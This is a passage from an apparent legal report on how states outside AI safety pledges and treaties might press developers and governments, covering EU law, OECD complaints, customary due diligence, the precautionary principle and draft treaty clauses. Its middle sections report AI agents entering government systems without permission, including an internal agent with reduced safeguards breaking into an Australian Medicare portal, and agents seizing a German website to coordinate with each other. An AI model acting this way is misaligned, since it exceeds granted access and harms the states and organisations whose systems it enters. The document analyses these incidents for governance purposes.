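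The best-known demand under the Seoul commitments came from legislators. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 as an "experimental" version, without the usual safety report. It published a short one about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April. In August some sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking its commitments. Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, and the former defence secretary Des Browne were among them. They asked the company to publish its safety evaluations on a fixed schedule, to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to name the outside bodies that test its models.

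Google DeepMind replied to the parliamentarians' letter that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that testers including the UK AI Security Institute had checked Gemini 2.5. The letter was persuasive about the purpose of the commitments, because a safety report is of little use to people if it is published after they have started using the model. But the company could defend itself on the wording, since the Seoul signatories had promised public transparency without defining deployment or saying how soon after release the transparency was due. The parliamentarians also spoke only for themselves, and DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so the exchange was not quite one between a foreign government and a foreign company.

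Canadian ministers did not need a pledge to put pressure on OpenAI, because they could threaten to legislate. In February 2026 an attacker killed several people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account the year before but had not told the police. Ministers summoned the company's representatives to Ottawa, and it agreed to alert the police more readily. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, criticised voluntary standards in comments to Global News, citing the families in Tumbler Ridge.

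In all these cases the demand went to the company. No government seems to have formally asked another to make a developer keep a safety pledge. One likely reason is that the developer's home government could correctly answer that it had promised nothing. A company that sells abroad has more to lose from ignoring a foreign government, particularly one that controls access to a large market.

### Rules of the outsider's own market

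A state that controls a market can impose the duty itself, regardless of what the company promised or to whom. The European Union has done this with its AI Act, which since August 2025 has imposed duties on companies that put general-purpose AI models on the EU market, wherever the companies are based. The heaviest duties apply to models that pose a systemic risk, which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 operations. The company in A would exceed that threshold by a factor of 300, so it would have to evaluate the model, reduce its serious risks, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

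Many of the leading developers have also signed a code of practice, which they can use to show that they comply. Under the code, a company should report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five. If an agent broke into a government network, C might therefore wait longer for a report than under the 72-hour rule between A and B, but EU law would back the duty to report.

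The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, and it sent requests for information the same month. A company that refuses to answer or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Unlike a letter about the Seoul commitments, these demands are backed by legal powers, and the Commission does not have to show that the EU was the intended beneficiary of a commitment.

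Smaller markets can act too. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, xAI's chatbot, because people were using it to make sexualised images of real women and children. Both governments restored access within weeks, after xAI promised safeguards. South Korea's own AI law also applies to foreign developers.

However, market rules mainly reach models that someone offers in the market. If the company in A trains a dangerous model and uses it only inside its own data centre, the AI Act may not apply. A developer may also leave a poor country rather than comply with its rules, and the ban may hurt that country's own citizens most. The developer's home state may object as well. At the Paris summit in 2025, the American vice president, JD Vance, attacked Europe's "excessive regulation" and complained that its rules on privacy and online platforms burdened American companies. That burden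 is a weak legal objection to a state regulating products sold on its own territory, although a trade agreement may limit what the state can require.

### Complaints under the OECD guidelines

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy states, has guidelines on responsible conduct for multinational companies. About fifty governments adhere to them, including the United States but not China. The guidelines do not legally bind companies, but the adhering governments have accepted a binding duty to run a national contact point, an office that receives complaints about companies.

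A complainant does not need to have suffered a loss or to come from a country that adheres to the guidelines. Trade unions and campaign groups bring most of the cases, but any interested party may file one, so C probably could too. The contact point decides whether the complaint is worth examining further, offers mediation, and publishes a statement at the end. A 2023 revision added that companies should look for and reduce the harm their technology may do. The guidelines also include a standard against misleading consumers, which a complainant can use to raise a broken safety pledge.

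A dispute over spyware shows how this can help people outside the system. In 2013 Privacy International and several other groups complained to the British contact point about Gamma International, saying that Bahrain had used the company's software to spy on activists. Bahrain does not adhere to the guidelines, but the British office took the case because Gamma was based in Britain. It could not confirm that Gamma had supplied Bahrain, but it found that the company's approach to human rights fell short of the guidelines and recommended changes. It had no power to award the activists anything.

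The location of AI developers is a problem for these complaints. The American contact point, part of the State Department, does not rule on whether a company has broken the guidelines. It only offers mediation, which the company can decline. A complaint about Mistral AI in France or DeepMind in Britain has a better chance of ending in a published finding.

### Are soft promises worth anything?

Critics of voluntary commitments argue that companies make them because nobody can enforce them. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Paris Declaration lacked enforcement power. It also notes that the signatories agreed no shared limits on risk. BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce the declaration and doubted how much it could achieve without the United States and China. Martin-Bariteau did not object to its content,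 but said that similar promises had failed before when no regulator followed them up.

The critics are right about enforcement, but companies do not seem to regard all voluntary commitments as inconsequential. Google and Meta signed the White House accord in September but did not sign the Paris Declaration in November, although both were voluntary. They may only have wanted to please their own government. They may also have expected people to hold them to the Paris commitments, in which developers promised to disclose known risks and to be able to shut models down during training.

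Domestic courts have sometimes let outsiders sue over a company's public statements. In 1998 the activist Marc Kasky sued Nike over its statements about conditions in the Asian factories that made its shoes. He had suffered no loss, but California law at the time let anyone sue over misleading advertising on behalf of the public, much like the *actio popularis* that the ICJ refused to Ethiopia and Liberia. California's highest court let the case proceed in 2002, and Nike settled the following year for $1.5 million.

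The aftermath supports the critics' fear that enforcement would lead companies to promise less. Nike announced that it would not publish its next social responsibility report, and in 2004 California's voters restricted such suits to people who had lost money or property. If every government could sue over the Seoul commitments, developers would probably write shorter ones. But American companies still publish privacy policies even though the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, treats a broken public promise as a deceptive practice. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay the agency $5 billion for violating an earlier privacy order. Companies seem to tolerate enforcement by one regulator with known powers better than lawsuits from anyone who wants to sue.

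Voluntary commitments can also help people who have been harmed, because they are evidence of what a careful company does. Courts in many countries compare a defendant's conduct with that of a reasonable business in its position. If an agent damages C's hospitals and the developer had no way to shut it down, the victims can point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all promised a shutdown mechanism in Paris. A developer that signed would find it hard to call the precaution impractical, and even one that did not sign would have to explain why its rivals thought it necessary.

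A court may also require more care than the industry has promised. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried them at the time. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may have been too slow to adopt an available precaution. A court in C could likewise find a developer careless even if it had kept all its pledges.

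## Whether general international law already obliges states to prevent harm from AI

If customary law already required every state to control dangerous AI development on its territory, C would not need a pledge or a treaty. It could accuse A of carelessness without relying on the cap of 10^27 operations, and A could not reply that it had promised C nothing. No international court has applied such a duty to AI, so lawyers argue from older cases, mainly the Trail Smelter arbitration, about a Canadian smelter, and the Corfu Channel case, about mines in Albanian waters.

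### Fumes and mines

In the 1920s farmers in Washington State complained that sulphur dioxide from a smelter at Trail, a few miles across the border in British Columbia, was ruining their crops and trees. A private company owned the smelter, but the United States took the matter up with Canada, and the two governments went to arbitration. In 1941 the *Trail Smelter* tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. This rule applies only when the case is "of serious consequence" and there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury.

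The Trail Smelter award helps a non-party state because it held Canada responsible for a private company's pollution. But it is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests, because Canada had already agreed to pay for earlier damage and the arbitrators relied heavily on American decisions in disputes between US states.

The *Corfu Channel* case arose after two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in October 1946 and more than forty sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. The ICJ still held Albania responsible in 1949, because nobody could have laid them without the Albanian coastguards noticing, and Albania had warned no one. The judges relied on every state's duty not to "allow knowingly" the use of its territory for acts contrary to other states' rights. They refused to presume that a government knows everything that happens on its territory, but they accepted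 circumstantial evidence of Albania's knowledge because a foreign victim can hardly investigate there. C would also need to rely on circumstantial evidence if the training logs were in A.

Lawyers often cite these cases together, but they support different claims. Under *Corfu Channel*, C has to show that A knew of the danger or must have known, and that the harmful act infringed C's rights. Under the *Trail Smelter* line, which covers activities that are lawful in themselves, such as smelting zinc or training a model, a government is expected to look for the risk in advance. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay, the ICJ confirmed that customary law obliges a state to use all the means at its disposal to keep activities on its territory from causing significant damage to another state's environment.

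### How much care

This is a duty of due diligence, so A breaches it only if it failed to take the measures one could expect of a well-run government. More dangerous activities demand more care. In 2001 the International Law Commission described what the duty involves in a separate set of articles on preventing harm across borders. Under these articles, the state should make the activity subject to its permission, assess the risk to other countries, notify and consult those likely to suffer, and warn them without delay in an emergency. The articles are not a treaty, and lawyers disagree about which of them reflect customary law.

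The Commission's definition of risk suits frontier AI well because it includes "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm" as well as a high probability of significant harm. C would need credible evidence that the model in A had a real chance of causing disastrous harm, even if that chance was low.

C may have a claim even if no accident has happened. Costa Rica built a road along the San Juan River, which belongs to Nicaragua, without first assessing the environmental effects. In 2015 the ICJ found no proof that the road had caused Nicaragua significant harm, but it still held that Costa Rica had breached its duty to make the assessment. C could argue that A similarly let a company train a model at three times the agreed cap without anyone examining the danger to other countries. But Nicaragua obtained only a declaration for this breach, and the Court was applying a rule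 about the environment.

### Harm without smoke

The Commission limited its 2001 articles to harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences", to exclude cases such as one country's monetary policy hurting another's exporters. A model that helped someone make a pathogen would fall within that limit. An AI agent that cut off a hospital's electricity probably would too, but one that only copied files probably would not.

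Governments disagree about whether a wider duty applies to computer networks. In 2015 a United Nations group of government experts agreed that states "should not knowingly allow" the use of their territory for wrongful cyber acts, but called this a voluntary norm. The United States said in 2021 that it had not found the state practice and legal conviction needed to establish a general duty of due diligence. Britain took a similar position. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, among others, regard the duty as binding in cyberspace. Australia has said that a state which knows of a wrongful cyber operation from its territory, and can stop it, "should" take reasonable steps, so it is unclear whether Australia means a legal obligation.

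Supporters of the duty note that the *Corfu Channel* judges stated it in general terms, and that states need not renegotiate a general rule for each new technology. Opponents answer that governments deliberately chose the word "should". They also worry that complying would require a state to monitor all its networks, which would seriously intrude on privacy. That worry is reasonable when the danger comes from individual criminals with laptops, but much weaker for frontier AI, where the government need only supervise a few companies whose names and data centres it already knows.

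The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and campaign groups, says in Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* that international law "arguably" requires states to exercise care when they allow people to develop and deploy AI agents on their territory. It also warns that states are usually responsible for foreseeable harm, but an agent may do something nobody predicted.

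*Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (International Law Blog, 2026) distinguishes factual causation from legal causation. Factual causation means that the harm would not have happened without the conduct in question, while legal causation requires a link direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility. A government could fairly say that it did not foresee which website an agent would enter. But once several companies had reported the general danger of agents entering websites, the government could not convincingly claim that this danger was unforeseeable. A court might well consider foresight of the general danger sufficient.

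### An argument from extinction

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. The argument starts from the precautionary principle, best known from the Rio Declaration of 1992. Under this principle, a government facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

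Druzin and colleagues say that AI poses the kind of threat the precautionary principle covers, that the principle applies beyond the environment, and that it requires states to act. They then connect the principle to the right to life. Human rights courts and committees can hear complaints, but it may be hard to find a tribunal with the power to rule on precaution alone.

Extinction would be serious, so the first dispute is over how much evidence of a threat the principle requires. Druzin and colleagues rely mostly on experts' alarm, including a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as nuclear war. These opinions don't show that a catastrophe is likely, but the principle doesn't require that. In its 2011 opinion on seabed mining, the seabed chamber of the law of the sea tribunal required only "plausible indications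 of potential risks".

C has a decent case by that standard. The heads of major AI firms asked the United Nations for regulation in September 2026, and *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton 2026) treats such warnings as a reason for urgent legal efforts. A government that hosts those firms would find it hard to call the risk fanciful.

Uncertainty does not defeat the argument either, since the principle exists for cases where the science is incomplete. Druzin and colleagues quote Vanuatu's ambassador, who told climate negotiators in 1991 that small islands could not wait for proof: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." By 1991, however, scientists understood how greenhouse gases trap heat and disagreed mainly about how much warming would follow and how soon. Druzin and colleagues say AI is different because scientists disagree about whether the threat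 exists at all.

That makes it difficult to say what a state must do. The Rio Declaration refers to cost-effective measures, and a government that does not know how a catastrophe would happen cannot easily tell which measures would be effective. A might choose outside audits when C would prefer a cap on computing power, and a court would probably leave the choice to A.

Critics also object that precaution would give up too much. John McGinnis, an American law professor, argues that AI's benefits are certain and substantial while its existential risk is speculative. Others cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's complaint that a strong precautionary principle forbids everything, including doing nothing. Druzin and colleagues reply, correctly, that Sunstein accepts precaution against catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability. This is a good answer to critics who cite him, but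 Sunstein was writing about sensible policy, so his support is not evidence of what the law requires.

The weakest step is the claim that the precautionary principle is already general international law. The seabed chamber saw only "a trend" towards making it custom. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel said that no international court had yet authoritatively recognised it as a principle of general or customary law. Arie Trouwborst, a specialist on the subject, wrote in 2007 that in general international law it applied only to the environment. Druzin and colleagues report all this fairly, though mostly in footnotes. Later authority gives the claim more support. In 2024 the law of the sea tribunal said that states "must apply the precautionary approach" to marine pollution from greenhouse gases. But the tribunal was interpreting the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, so C could not simply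 apply its words to a data centre.

It is also unsettled whether the precautionary principle obliges a state to regulate. James Crawford thought the principle could be read as merely justifying regulation before the evidence is clear. A stronger reading would require an AI developer to prove its model safe before training or selling it. Druzin and colleagues favour something like this but acknowledge that it lacks sufficient international support, and in *Pulp Mills* the ICJ declined to reverse the burden of proof. Crawford's reading would still be useful to C if it banned A's models from its market and A complained that the ban breached a trade agreement.

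The last difficulty is whether A owes the duty to C. States mainly owe the right to life to people within their jurisdiction, and C's citizens live outside A's. In the UN Human Rights Committee's view, the duty also covers people abroad whose lives a state's activities affect directly and foreseeably. The European Court of Human Rights refused to extend jurisdiction in this way in April 2024, when six young people in Portugal brought a climate case against Portugal and 32 other states. The United States has long denied that the main human rights treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, applies outside US territory.

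C can avoid this problem if both states have joined the Covenant. A catastrophe caused by A's model would also kill A's own citizens, whom A undoubtedly has a duty to protect. The reasoning that let Belgium sue Senegal over torture would let C, as a fellow party, demand that A protect its own population, which would protect C's as well. The United States has accepted the Covenant's procedure for complaints by one state against another, although no government is known to have used it. China has signed the Covenant but never ratified it.

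C may not need the precautionary principle. The ordinary duty to prevent harm already covers a small chance of disaster, according to the International Law Commission, and extinction would certainly have physical consequences. Precaution could then help determine how much care A must take when the science is unclear, which is roughly how the seabed chamber used it. This argument is more modest than that of Druzin and colleagues, but a court could accept it without declaring a new customary principle.

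### How far the climate opinion helps

The ICJ's 2025 opinion on climate change is the most promising model, because it treats the customary duty to prevent harm to the climate as one owed to every state. The Court also said that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate private companies' emissions. C could make a similar argument about A's failure to regulate a private developer.

The comparison fails first on the scientific evidence. The Court could rely on government-approved reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to establish the cause of the danger and the cuts needed to limit it. There is no equivalent for AI training runs. A and B negotiated the cap of 10^27 operations, and no body of research shows that a model becomes dangerous at that point.

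The judges could also use three decades of climate treaties to work out how much care customary law requires, but no treaty in force limits the training of frontier AI models. The EU's rules and companies' published safety frameworks offer some guidance on what a careful government might require, but they are not agreements among states. Although the treaty between A and B is such an agreement, a court might hesitate to derive a worldwide standard from two governments' promises.

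The climate is also a single system, so emissions anywhere affect everyone, and that shared interest was the Court's main reason for treating the duty as owed to all. Most AI incidents damage particular computers in particular countries, which makes them more like the fumes at Trail. The injured state may have a claim, but other states would find it harder to claim an interest. The climate analogy fits better for a model that might escape human control altogether, because no country could expect to be spared.

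Harm from AI is easier to trace to its source than harm from climate change. A flood in one country is very hard to attribute to another country's emissions, because every state has contributed to the warming. An AI agent usually has one developer, who may have kept records of what the agent did.

### An agent in the Medicare portal

In 2026 governments had real AI incidents to consider. The best documented involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government released in November. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which ran without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), after failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent broke into a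 portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved both public and non-public data.

By 12 August OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally. The company had been reviewing past training and testing after its agents hacked Hugging Face, an American AI company, in July. It did not tell Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Australia added to the delay, as staff first saw the message nearly 36 hours later and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator.

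Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach in New York, where he and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, were attending the UN General Assembly. According to AP's *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, he had told Altman of Australia's "extreme concern" and his disappointment at the late notice. He said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. The government was not confident it understood what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September.

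Albanese's deputy, Richard Marles, called the breach unacceptable but its impact "relatively minor", according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). The agent had seen aggregated statistics but no one's medical records. Marles also said the system had not been "in any way compromised", which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's email, in which the company wrote that its model had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server.

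On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. Altman had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon said the company had wanted to establish more of the facts before giving notice, but had learned to do so even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he accepted Australia might never have discovered the breach by itself. Agents had entered at least five federal and state government websites in Australia, and OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of similar incidents.

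In the German case, a swarm of OpenAI agents took over a website in the spring of 2026 and used it as a bulletin board for other agents. The takeover became public only in September. Canada's grievance over the Tumbler Ridge attack was that OpenAI had not contacted the police, not that an agent had acted without permission.

### What could they claim from Washington?

Australia could hold the United States directly responsible for the break-in only if the agent's conduct counted as American state conduct. This would be simple if the armed forces had run the agent, because their conduct is the state's own. Zigane, in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, explains that the harder cases involve private groups. The ICJ asks whether the state had effective control of the conduct, while the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted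 overall control of an armed group as sufficient.

OpenAI meets neither test on the known facts. It is a private company that was evaluating its own model, and nothing suggests that an American official ordered or directed the work.

A claim for lack of care avoids this problem, because Australia would be complaining of the US government's own failure to supervise. Australia could argue that the government let a company run an agent with reduced safeguards and access to the internet, without requiring adequate containment or prompt notice to foreign victims. Kwon's admission that the company's response "was not good enough" would help show that better practice was possible, but because it came from the company, it would not prove what the US government should have done.

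The timing favours the United States, because neither the Hugging Face attack nor the hijacking of the German site was public in June. Australia would have to show that American officials already knew of such dangers, or should have. If an intrusion happened in 2027, the United States could no longer claim that it was unaware of them, but it could point to the companies' White House accord. A court would then have to decide whether a voluntary accord is adequate care, and a government that can legislate might struggle to defend relying on promises alone.

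Australia would also have trouble showing that the harm was serious. Its deputy prime minister had called the impact minor, and the non-public statistics were later published. Australia had to close the portal and move the data to more secure systems, at some cost, but this harm is far from the "serious consequence" the *Trail Smelter* tribunal required and may fall short of significant harm. The German claim seems no stronger unless the takeover caused unreported damage.

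Canada could point to deaths, so the kind and gravity of the harm would not be in doubt. But a person carried out the attack in Canada, and a call to the police might not have prevented it. Canada would also have to show that the United States had a duty to make American companies report dangerous users to foreign police. Customary law has no known general duty of this kind.

### Sovereignty without intent

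A breach of sovereignty may require less harm. In *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Tsvetelina van Benthem takes two grounds for such a breach from the Tallinn Manual, an influential expert study of the law on cyber operations. They are infringing a state's territorial integrity and interfering with or usurping its inherently governmental functions. She assumes for the sake of argument that respect for sovereignty is a binding rule in cyberspace, which some governments dispute. Britain has denied since 2018 that any such specific rule exists. Germany accepts the rule but excludes negligible effects, while France takes a broader view of what breaches it.

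Running a public health insurance system is a governmental function on most views, so Australia might use the second ground. But reading statistics did little to stop the government from running Medicare. If the server was in Australia, the test file is better evidence of an effect on Australian territory. A tiny file that did no damage would fall below Germany's threshold, but France's view would help Australia more.

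Van Benthem asks what would happen if a state used an AI model to defend itself and the model, without its operators' knowledge, interfered with another state's sovereignty. Under the general law of responsibility, the lack of intent would probably be no defence. According to the International Law Commission, only the act of the state matters unless the particular rule requires a mental element. It is contested whether the duty to respect sovereignty includes such an element.

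The crash of Cosmos 954 supports the view that a state can violate another state's sovereignty without intending to. In January 1978 the Soviet satellite, which carried a nuclear reactor, fell out of control and scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Nobody thought the Soviet Union had meant to do it. Canada relied mainly on a treaty that makes states liable for damage from their space objects, but it also claimed a violation of its sovereignty. The Soviet Union paid three million Canadian dollars in 1981 without admitting liability, so the settlement does not prove that the sovereignty claim was valid. Canada's claim is still a precedent for a government alleging a violation of sovereignty by a machine that was out of control.

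The satellite belonged to the Soviet state, whereas the agent in the Medicare portal belonged to OpenAI. Only a state can breach this obligation, so Australia would have to attribute the agent's conduct to a state before intent mattered. This could change quickly if governments hand their own cyber defence to AI agents. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* also discusses responsibility for failures during the development or purchase of a military system, before it has been used.

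### Complaints to the company

Albanese complained to Altman, parliament questioned Kwon, and the taskforce is examining Australian law. Press coverage of the affair records no Australian protest to the US government, and there seems to be no publicly known protest from Germany or Canada over their own cases. The US debate has also centred on companies. McCabe, in *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?*, describes an unlikely coalition that wants to make AI firms legally responsible when their systems go rogue.

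There are ordinary reasons for this. OpenAI had the facts and could apologise, change its procedures and face charges, while a protest to an ally would have strained relations and achieved little. Australia may also not want a strict rule on sovereignty. Kurosaki (2026) explains in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* that a firm rule protects a state from foreign intrusions but restricts its own cyber operations abroad. If reading a few non-public files breached Australia's sovereignty, Australian intelligence agencies could be breaching other states' sovereignty when they read files on foreign servers.

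Silence could hurt later claimants, because customary law develops from what governments do and what they say they are obliged to do. The United States could cite these cases as evidence that even affected governments thought it had no duty, but that would read too much into them. A state may stay quiet out of courtesy or because it lacks evidence, and a handful of incidents in one year proves little about what governments believe the law is.

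If an agent from A entered C's network, C could easily avoid the problem by dealing with the company, as Australia did, and also writing to A's government to reserve its legal rights without claiming that A had already broken the law.

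## Whether AI treaties should let non-parties complain

The drafters of an AI treaty can require a body to read and respond to complaints from outsiders, which general international law mostly does not do. They have to weigh whether outsiders would add enough to the parties' own monitoring to make up for losing the governments that such a clause might scare away.

### The Council of Europe convention

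The first binding AI treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, gives non-parties very little. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). By October 2026, twenty states and the European Union had signed, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The Convention needs five ratifications, so it is not yet in force, and every government is still a non-party, including those that signed.

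Governments often tell an outsider that wants rights under a treaty to join it, but some outsiders may be unable to join the Council of Europe's AI convention. The EU, Council members and the non-member states that took part in the drafting can sign. Any other state needs an invitation, which requires the unanimous consent of the parties. China took no part in the drafting, so a single party could keep it out by withholding consent.

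Once the Convention is in force, a Conference of the Parties can make recommendations on how to interpret and apply the text. Each party must report to the Conference within two years of joining and periodically after that. Article 29 covers only disputes between parties, who must negotiate or choose another peaceful means of settling them. It gives no court jurisdiction over these disputes, so even a party cannot force another to answer a claim.

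Article 25 helps C most. It encourages parties to involve non-parties, "as appropriate", when they exchange information about AI's effects on human rights and democracy. C could cite it when asking to join those exchanges, but a party that refused would not break any rule.

The Convention would also not cover most of what worries C about the training run. A party does not have to apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. The Convention does not cover national defence at all. It also excludes research on systems that nobody can use yet, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A could fairly say that the research exclusion covers a model still in training. However, the Convention's encouragement to share information still applies, and it expressly extends to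 risks that arise in research.

The parties could improve C's position without amending the Convention. They must agree on rules of procedure by consensus within a year of its entry into force, and those rules could let the Conference receive complaints from anyone. The Council of Europe's 1979 Bern Convention on wildlife does not mention complaints from the public, but its parties' standing committee has examined them for decades, including a long-running one about turtle beaches on the Greek island of Zakynthos.

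### Drafts for a stricter treaty

Researchers have proposed much tougher treaties. The most detailed comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at every mental task, to cause human extinction if developers build it with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. The run in A would be 3,000 times the limit.

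Article I of this draft treats non-parties as a danger to contain. Each party must assist, or at least not obstruct, "reasonable measures" by other parties to prevent superintelligence in non-party states. Only parties may own chips or chip factories that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. The article commits the parties to a process for settling disputes, but gives non-parties no matching right to complain about a party.

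An Executive Council, at first made up only of the United States and China, approves challenge inspections, which are visits to a suspected site at another state's request. Its general rule is to act by consensus. If C had evidence of a secret training run in one of those two countries, an inspection would apparently need that country's agreement.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version published alongside the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spreads this power more widely. Its council has fifteen seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for states elected by region. A majority can approve an inspection. C would still have no vote, but it would need to persuade at most eight governments, and neither the United States nor China could block an inspection alone.

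The same version has a secrecy rule that drafters could adapt for non-parties. The treaty's agency keeps information about declared training runs to itself unless it finds a violation, and then it gives every party enough information to judge the matter. Extending this disclosure to "any non-party that the violation may affect" would help C without giving non-parties wider access to the agency's files.

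*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a more permissive treaty that would let developers exceed a computing threshold if they passed audits of their models, security and governance. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The network could easily act on an outsider's tip, because an auditor can check a claim no matter who makes it. Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers favour international agreements partly because AI's harms cross borders, and that is also the main reason to hear from countries outside the agreement.

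Outsiders' opinions matter most under the assumptions of *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), which describes a hypothetical agreement between the NATO countries and China that some states with weaker AI industries do not join. If the signatories cannot switch off one another's data centres, the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. A complaint channel would then help enforce the agreement by making cheating more embarrassing.

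But Finke also expects states to break an agreement, or refuse to sign it, if it takes away too much of their sovereignty. The paper recommends that a state withdrawing because of extraordinary events give four months' notice. A government tired of accusations could leave before a slow complaints procedure finished, if it could present its reasons as extraordinary.

The UN institution that 22 political leaders asked governments to consider in September 2026 could avoid much of the problem of non-party complaints, because nearly every state is a UN member. A state could complain about another member of the institution even if neither had joined an AI treaty. Similarly, a committee of the International Labour Organization examines complaints against member states that have not ratified the relevant conventions. The idea is still at an early stage, so its supporters could ask for complaint rules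 from the start.

### Five possible clauses

A and B could let C act under their treaty in several ways. The most powerful, and probably the narrowest, is an express right for third states, which Article 36 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows:

> Each Party undertakes to notify any State, whether or not a Party, of a serious incident that may affect it, within 72 hours.

Governments accepted similar wording after the Chernobyl accident of April 1986. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. Under the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, concluded that September, a party must notify "those States which are or may be physically affected", and the text does not limit them to parties. If A ignored such a clause, it would wrong C directly. The clause works for warnings because A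 sends them to C, but it would not by itself let C enforce the cap.

A right to complain to the treaty's secretariat would cover the cap too:

> Any State may send the Secretariat evidence that a Party has exceeded the limit in Article 1. The Secretariat shall ask that Party for an explanation within 14 days and tell the State concerned the result.

C would have no claim against A under this clause, but A would have to explain its conduct to a body it had helped to create. The secretariat could also keep C's name confidential, which would matter if C depended on A's aid. The clause's weakness is that the parties pay the secretariat's staff, who may hesitate to press the largest contributor.

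An independent committee would be less exposed to that pressure, and it could hear from people as well as governments:

> A committee of independent experts shall consider communications from any State, organisation or person alleging that a Party has not complied with this Treaty.

The model for such complaints is the Aarhus Convention of 1998, a mostly European treaty on the public's right to environmental information and to a say in environmental decisions. Its compliance committee has nine members who serve in a personal capacity, and anyone may complain to it. The committee rejects anonymous, abusive or manifestly unreasonable complaints and considers whether the complainant could have used a national remedy. A new party may opt out of the complaints procedure for up to four years.

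The Aarhus case closest to state C's situation is a complaint about Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station in England. A German local politician argued that Britain had not properly consulted people in Germany, who could suffer in a serious accident. In 2017 the committee agreed that Britain had failed to give the German public a reasonable chance to learn about the project. Germany was itself a party, but the complaint did not need the German government's support. Citizens of C could make a similar argument about a training run if the treaty between A and B required consultation.

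A right to request an inspection goes furthest:

> Any State that presents credible evidence of a prohibited training run may request an inspection. The inspection shall go ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote against it within 48 hours.

The voting rule comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which only parties may request an inspection and the council has 12 hours to stop it. If inspections go ahead by default, A needs many allies to prevent one, but under a consensus rule it may need none. A separate UN procedure offers a precedent for non-parties, since it lets any UN member ask the Secretary-General to investigate the alleged use of chemical or biological weapons. Syria requested such an investigation in March 2013, before it had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Britain and France reported other incidents there. That September the inspectors,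 who had needed Syria's consent to enter, reported that sarin had been used near Damascus the month before. But that procedure covers the use of weapons, which leaves victims and traces, and a training run may leave neither.

The mildest option is observer status:

> States that are not Parties may attend meetings of the Parties, receive the documents and speak, but may not vote.

Germany and Norway attended the first meeting of the parties to the nuclear ban treaty as observers in 2022 and made clear they did not intend to join. As an observer, C could ask about the training run in front of every party. A would not have to answer, and the parties could move sensitive discussions into a closed session.

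### What outsiders would add

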